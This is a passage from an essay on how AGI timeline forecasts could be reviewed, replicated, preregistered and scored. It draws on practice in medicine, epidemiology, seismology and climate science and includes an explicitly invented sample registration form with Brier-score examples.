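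Reviewers can also improve a paper without finding its errors. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes an earlier study of reports on real clinical trials, in which reviewers missed more omissions than they detected. They asked for few changes, but most of these were helpful, such as toning down conclusions to match the results.

This suggests that reviewers might have helped *AI 2027* most with its presentation. A careful reader of the timelines forecast could have asked for a range for the starting horizon, or for the warning about intuitive judgement that the team added only eight months later.

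Reviewers would have been less likely to find the bug in the research speed-up. They would have had to examine the code, as titotal did, and a typical two-hour review leaves little time for that.

Peer review also can't replace the intuitions behind the forecast. Different reviewers might have demanded different growth curves, and none of those changes would necessarily have made the predicted date more accurate.

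### Few people rebuild the models

None of these routes normally includes replication, in which independent researchers repeat the work to see whether they get the same result. Sarma and colleagues find that a single team or person usually produces each influential forecasting model. Outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. In weather forecasting and economics, competing groups and national agencies have refined rival models for decades.

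Volunteers have done some of this work. Adamczewski did it for the AI Impacts survey answers, Crox for Davidson's compute model, and titotal for the *AI 2027* code.

The first two checks moved dates by more than a decade. That is worrying but may not be typical, because someone who repeats an analysis and gets the same answer has less reason to write about it. Crox's result is also due more to newer data than to any mistake by Davidson.

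All three volunteers started from the original team's data or model, so any error they missed there would have carried over into their own results. In a stronger test, a second team would build its own model without seeing the first team's inputs or results. If the two teams then got similar dates, readers would have more reason for confidence than when one team gets similar dates from several of its own methods.

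Sarma and colleagues recommend funding this kind of scrutiny at universities, in government, in civil society and through international partnerships. They want the people who do it to be independent of the AI companies whose progress they are forecasting. They also want forecasters to compare their models' predictions with what happens, and to show how the results change under different assumptions.

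The measurements behind the forecasts also need to be repeated independently. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that outside evaluators often get substantially lower benchmark scores than AI developers report for their own models. A forecaster who relies on the developers' figures may therefore overestimate current AI capabilities, and a second forecast based on the same figures would have the same problem.

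Replicating METR's time horizons would be expensive. Because most of METR's tasks are private, a second team would have to write new ones and pay skilled people to attempt them. If about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, as in METR's own study, the team would pay for many days of work that produced no completion time.

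## What would preregistration and reporting standards require of an AGI forecast?

Preregistration mainly guards against choosing the question after seeing the answer. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a researcher compares patients on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the researcher then writes up that outcome as the point of the trial, readers will think the result had only a 5% chance of being a fluke. A researcher who has already registered the main outcome can't do this without someone noticing.

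Registration seems to have made a large difference in medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, found that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments published before 2000 reported a benefit on the main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later, when registration had become normal, reported one. Other changes in how researchers run trials may explain part of the drop.

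A dated forecast already has some of the protection that preregistration provides. A forecaster in 2025 can't look up what happens in 2030, and a dated public post makes it hard to claim later that the forecast was different. But forecasters rarely specify in the post what would count as being right.

### What a forecaster can still change

The definition of the milestone can change, as it did when the AI Futures Project replaced the superhuman coder with the slightly easier automated coder. The team may have had good reasons, but if an automated coder arrives on time, that won't confirm the earlier forecast of a superhuman coder.

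A forecast's meaning can also change when the report words the question differently from the survey. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario most closely matched reality. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute corrected the wording of its report after criticism.

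People can dispute whether a forecast came true even when its resolution criteria include a number. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the test in training. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking but released a substantially different version. A forecast that "AI will score 90%" therefore needs to specify which version of the model counts, who runs the test and whether the questions are secret.

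Forecasters also choose which of their models to stand by. If a team has several dates in circulation, as the *AI 2027* team did from the start, and doesn't say which one people should score, it can point to the closest one afterwards.

Preregistration would also require a forecast to name who will judge whether it came true, which is often the forecaster, and to define the conditions that would excuse a miss. An assumption of "no substantial deliberate slowdown", for example, leaves room to argue about whether a one-month pause at one company counts.

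### Which studies of AGI timing were preregistered?

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the clearest case. Grace and colleagues state that they preregistered both the survey and its analysis. They describe the 2022 round in the same passage but mention a registration only for 2023. They also published the full questionnaire and the anonymised answers, which let Adamczewski try other methods of analysis.

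A survey team needs preregistration for the usual reason, because it has all the answers in front of it when it chooses what to report. The 2023 survey offered at least three routes to a headline:

| Method | Years until human-level performance | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate from progress so far in respondents' own fields | 19 | 2042 |
| Ask about every task (HLMI) | 24 | 2047 |
| Ask about every occupation (full automation of labour) | 93 | 2116 |

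Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed that progress would continue at the same speed. A team that wanted an alarming or reassuring date could have found one in the same data.

Reporting standards should also cover smaller choices, such as how to treat respondents who wrote "never" instead of a number of years. For 2023 the team replaced "never" with 100 million years, but for 2022 it had used the largest number that any other respondent gave. The change probably has little effect on the 50% date for HLMI, but readers comparing the two rounds shouldn't have to work that out for themselves.

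Registering a method doesn't make it right, and keeping it fixed preserves its errors along with its good decisions. The survey asked about HLMI within 40 years, but used 50 years for most other milestones. This began as a mistake in an earlier round, and the team sensibly kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable. The registration also includes no method for scoring the 2047 date, since a survey of opinion doesn't need a rule for deciding when HLMI has arrived.

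The modelling teams could adopt one part of preregistration with little effort. If each *AI 2027* author had publicly recorded their inputs before anyone ran the August 2026 model, readers could have checked that the inputs came before the results.

### The checklist for epidemic forecasts

Epidemiologists had a similar problem with outbreak forecasts, which often left out details that readers needed to judge or repeat them. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) responded with *Recommended Reporting Items for Epidemic Forecasting and Prediction Research*, known as the EPIFORGE 2020 guidelines. A group of specialists rated and revised a list of items until they agreed on a checklist of 19.

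Under the checklist, authors should state what they are forecasting and whether they made the forecast before or after the events. They should describe their data and assumptions, and share the code and data or explain why they can't. They should also say how they tested the model, compare it with a simpler one where possible, and describe its uncertainty in words a non-specialist can follow. If they publish the forecast as data, they should date and number each version.

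Nearly all of this would work for AGI forecasts. The April 2025 timelines forecast for *AI 2027* would have done well on several items, because it included its code, explained most of its inputs and gave 80% ranges. It would have done badly on testing, because nobody had run the model on past data. It would also have done badly on describing weaknesses, because the warning about intuitive judgement came eight months later. An author filling in the form would at least have had to notice both gaps.

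EPIFORGE's main achievement is agreement on what a complete report contains. It does not claim that complete reports make more accurate forecasts, and there is no obvious reason why they should. A team can complete all 19 checklist items and still choose the wrong growth curve. Epidemiologists also find out within weeks how many people fell ill, so readers can soon check whether a well-documented model was accurate. Readers of an AGI forecast may have only its documentation to judge it by for years.

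### Testing earthquake forecasts

Seismologists went further and had forecasts tested independently of the forecasters. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) Test of Earthquake Forecasts in California* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes a competition in which teams had to submit their forecasts before a five-year test began in January 2006. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, and each team gave the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or more in every cell. The test used the same area, period, minimum magnitude and earthquake catalogue for every team, so no team could explain away a miss by choosing different ones.

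The competition led to the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), which has run this kind of test since 2007. Modellers can hand over their code, and a testing centre runs it on new data without their involvement. By 2018, according to Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, CSEP had four testing centres on four continents, and their results were informing official hazard models.

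Much of this could also work for the inputs to AGI forecasts. A testing centre could hold frozen versions of several timeline models, give each the same new measurements every quarter, and publish how well each had predicted them. Forecasters could still improve their models, but each improved version would start a new record, and the old version's record would continue.

The Californian test also shows that a test can provide less evidence than its number of events suggests. There were 31 qualifying earthquakes in five years, but one was a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in northern Mexico and 16 of the others could be linked to it, so more than half of the data came from a single sequence. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, because one strong new model can beat a dozen forecasts in a week. A test on moderate earthquakes is also weaker evidence about rare, enormous ones, just as a test on next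 year's benchmark scores is weaker evidence about AGI.

### How climate reports use unreviewed sources

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gives priority to peer-reviewed literature. Its authors may also use work that no journal has reviewed, such as reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but they must critically assess its quality first and make copies available to reviewers. Blogs, social media and broadcasts are not acceptable sources, and newspapers and magazines generally aren't either.

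The IPCC tightened its rules on sources without peer review after an embarrassing error. In 2007 it reported that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, a date taken from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The IPCC's procedures already told authors to check such sources, but in 2010 it admitted that they hadn't applied its standards properly. The rule couldn't prevent the error unless someone traced the citation back to its origin.

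The standards for tracing and assessing sources would also help officials and reviewers who write about AGI. Following them might have stopped RAND's review from repeating a discredited finding about expert predictions.

The IPCC's ban on citing blogs would work badly for AGI forecasts, because so many forecasts and corrections appear there. A report that followed it strictly could cite RAND's review but not titotal's critique. It would be better to judge each source by what its authors have disclosed, including whether they have shared their code and whether anyone outside the team has run it.

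### A sample registration

The form below applies these ideas to one forecast, registered on 1 January 2027. The forecaster and all the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that can complete long software projects without human help |
| Criteria | One named system completes at least 80 of 100 unpublished projects, each of which took an experienced engineer one to four weeks. Reviewers who don't know who did the work decide whether it is good enough to use. The AI must cost no more than the engineer. It must then pass again on 100 new projects. |
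| Judge | Three named people who work for neither the forecaster nor an AI company, plus named substitutes. The majority decides within 60 days and publishes its reasons. |
| Probabilities | 20% by the end of 2027, 35% by 2028, 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035. The other 20% is for later or never. |
| Slowdown | The figures above allow for one. Without a slowdown the chance by the end of 2030 is 70%, and with one it is 30%. A slowdown means that a law, an agreement or a company's own decision stops one of the three largest developers from training new leading models for at least six months before 2031. |
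| Code and data | Version 1.0, in a public archive that the forecaster can't edit. The data end on 31 December 2026. |
| Sensitivity analysis | The 2030 probability with each input set in turn to its 10th and 90th percentile, and with each growth curve the forecaster considered. |
| Interim milestone | A 50% chance that METR reports an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by the end of 2027, on the suite it introduced in November 2026. If it does, the 2030 probability rises to 75%. If not, it falls to 45%. |
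| Revisions | On the first day of each quarter, even if nothing has changed. Each revision separates the effects of new data, changes to the model and changes of judgement. Old versions stay public and keep their scores. |
| Conflicts of interest | Funding, jobs, investments and bets that depend on AI progress, and any private information that affected the forecast. |
| Scoring | Brier score, calculated at each deadline and not before. |

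Most of these entries take a few minutes to write, but the criteria take much longer because each has to work even when someone wants the answer to be yes. For example, a system that can do only 75% of such projects would still complete 80 or more out of 100 about 15% of the time. If developers entered five systems like that, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.85⁵, or 56%. As in the drug trial with 20 outcomes, more attempts make a false positive more likely. Requiring a system to pass twice cuts its chance from 15% to about 2%.

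The milestone is a compromise. It is close to the automated coder, but it depends on a test that someone could run rather than on whom a company would lay off, which no judge could determine. A reader might reasonably think that passing the test is easier than replacing a company's engineers, and can say so in 2027, before anyone knows the result.

Forecasters who register separate probabilities for AGI with and without a government slowdown can't later use a slowdown to excuse a missed forecast. In this example, the forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance without a slowdown and a 30% chance with one. The forecaster also gives a slowdown a 25% chance, so the overall probability is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30%, or 60%. Whatever governments do, at least one of these forecasts can be scored.

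The interim milestone passes a similar check. The two later probabilities, 75% and 45%, average to today's 60%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. Writing them down also prevents the common evasion of treating good news as confirmation and bad news as irrelevant. The entry names a particular METR task suite because METR changed its suite twice in 2026. The judges would need authority to choose a substitute if METR stopped using that one.

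A fixed timetable for revisions matters because forecasters may otherwise publish when they have something exciting to report. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates, but the second-quarter update came out in August. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* attributes the delay to the rush to finish *AI 2040* and another post, and to the time needed to change the model. These are ordinary reasons, but a short "no change yet" notice in July would have kept the record complete.

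The entry on conflicts covers measurements as well as forecasters. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it didn't know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced results for its o3 model. A forecaster who plans to resolve a question with a benchmark should find out who paid for it and who has seen the answers.

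### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is a perfect score, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose a sceptic registers a 5% chance for the same milestone by the end of 2030. The two forecasts would score:

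| Forecast | It happens | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |

The sceptic does extremely well if nothing happens and extremely badly if something does. The first forecaster takes less risk in both directions.

The scoring rule's main virtue is that forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes the chance is 60% and reports 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, or 0.24. Reporting 100% to attract attention raises the expected score to 0.40, and reporting 5% to seem cautious raises it to about 0.54. Pundits who make headlines by predicting "AGI by 2030" face no such penalty, because they get credit if it arrives and are usually forgotten if it doesn't.

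The judges can score the whole spread of dates by averaging the Brier scores for the four deadlines, which seems fair because it penalizes near misses less than large ones. If the milestone arrived in 2029, the sample forecast would get 0.04 for 2027, 0.1225 for 2028, 0.16 for 2030 and 0.04 for 2035, an average of about 0.09. If it arrived in 2031, the average would be about 0.14.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can bias the results. A question can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens, but it can resolve "no" only at the deadline. If someone counted only the settled questions in 2028, they would find mostly events that happened early, and forecasters who expect everything soon would look more accurate than they are. The sample form avoids this by scoring each question at its deadline.

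### Why one event can't establish calibration

Calibration compares stated probabilities with how often events happen. A single event either happens or doesn't, so it can't show whether a 60% forecast was well calibrated. The four deadlines in the sample add little evidence, because one arrival date determines the outcome of all four.

Measuring calibration takes many independent forecasts. If ten events each have a 60% chance of happening, the share that happen will typically differ from 60% by about 15 percentage points through luck alone. With 100 events, the typical difference is still about five points. Forecasts of the first AGI can't provide such a sample because they all concern a single event.

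One result is still some evidence about which of two forecasts to believe. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, that outcome was 12 times as likely under the 60% forecast as under the 5% one (0.60 ÷ 0.05). If it doesn't, that outcome was about 2.4 times as likely under the 5% forecast (0.95 ÷ 0.40). So arrival would be strong evidence against the 5% forecast, but non-arrival would be only mild evidence against the 60% one. If the milestone didn't arrive, someone who had thought both forecasts equally credible would still give the 60% forecast about a 30% chance of being the better one.

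### RAND's proposals for adversarial testing

There won't be enough AGI events to check forecasting models against, so Sarma and colleagues recommend other tests, ideally run by people trying to make the models fail. They would like independent teams to rebuild *Biological Anchors* and similar models and vary the main inputs. They also want rival models with different structures, to find out whether forecasts agree because of the evidence or because the models share an error.

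Another proposal is to borrow red teams from intelligence analysis. A red team assumes that a forecast has failed and works out how. For *AI 2027*, it might have started with a world in which nobody has a superhuman coder by 2035 and looked for the assumption most likely to be responsible. titotal did much of this for two of the model's weakest parts, but chose the targets alone and after publication. A commissioned team could do it before release and would have to cover the rest of the model, including the forecast of what follows a superhuman coder.

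The most useful proposal may be Sarma and colleagues' call for a single public document that lists what each leading model assumes for each input. Currently, anyone who wants to know why two teams' forecasts differ by ten years has to read both reports and often the code. Readers who could compare the assumptions side by side might find that most of the gap came from one number, as it did with algorithmic progress in *Biological Anchors*.

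They also propose frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. An American intelligence research agency ran a tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015, and tracking accuracy identified people and methods that did much better than simple baselines. For AI, they describe an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that compared forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform underestimated progress the most. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

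Such results could guide how much weight to give each group's views on the near future. Applying those weights to AGI forecasts is harder, and Sarma and colleagues call it an open problem. In a survey of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, but it points out that the two don't have to go together. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, disagree mainly about how much can be learned from benchmarks, so a tournament on benchmark scores could run for years without settling their disagreement.

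Interim milestones would be better if the two sides disagreed about whether they would be reached. Each side could name an event in the next two years that the other thinks unlikely. Finding such events may take some effort, since Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors looked for disagreements like this in 2025 and found none in the near term.

### Objections

Registering a forecast in a free public archive costs almost nothing, but testing it can be expensive. The sample needs 200 projects, and if they average two and a half weeks each, they would take 500 weeks of work, or about ten years of one engineer's time. At a hypothetical $200,000 a year, that is $2 million before paying reviewers. Judges could save most of this by using projects that companies have already finished but never published. Small teams and individual bloggers couldn't pay for even the cheaper version, so they would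 do better to share a few standard milestones than to design their own.

Forecasters who revise every few months can't wait for a journal, but they can register a forecast without waiting for anyone. After the first version, most entries stay the same and an update means changing a few numbers. Independent testing is slower. Sarma and colleagues accept that most of their proposals won't matter if AGI arrives very soon. They argue for going ahead because building infrastructure that turns out to be unnecessary would be a much smaller mistake than neglecting it and turning out to need it.

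AI companies keep some of the most important evidence about AI progress secret, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. A forecaster who has seen such evidence can publish two sets of probabilities, one with it and one without, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on evidence they can't check.

The forecaster can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. Once secrecy is no longer needed, the forecaster releases the file and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. A match proves that the evidence existed when the fingerprint was published, but not that it was correct. A forecaster could still publish fingerprints of ten files with different predictions and release only the one that turned out to be right. To prevent this, the registration would have to state how many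 files there are and promise to release them all.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that, in the longer term, AI companies record in a standard format how much of their research is automated, so that they can later share summaries with regulators or trusted evaluators without revealing the details. They expect companies to hesitate, because none wants to be the first to give such figures to rivals or regulators.

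A preregistered milestone can lose its relevance before the forecast is scored. Sarma and colleagues note that AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, without much change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean once AI has crossed them. The same could happen to the sample milestone. By 2030 the software test might look like a poor guide to anything important, and the forecaster would have a score for a question that nobody cares about. That is a real loss, but the problem is worse for an unregistered forecast, because its author can later adopt whichever meaning is convenient.

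AGI forecasters agree on very little about method, whereas clinical researchers broadly agree on how to run a trial. Sarma and colleagues wonder whether the field lacks even shared standards for what counts as evidence. Detailed rules could therefore favour the approaches their writers prefer, probably those with code, over careful judgement from someone without a model. So the sample form has forecasters disclose their methods without prescribing any. A person with no model could write "judgement" under code and data and complete every other line.

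Not every event in a scenario is a forecast, so *AI 2027* didn't need to register them all, but it could have listed the 20 or so claims it was meant to be judged on, with a probability for each. The reader who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had to pick out the predictions years later and guess how seriously he had meant some of them. A page at the back listing the predictions and their probabilities would have made this unnecessary, and he could still have made the story as vivid as he liked.
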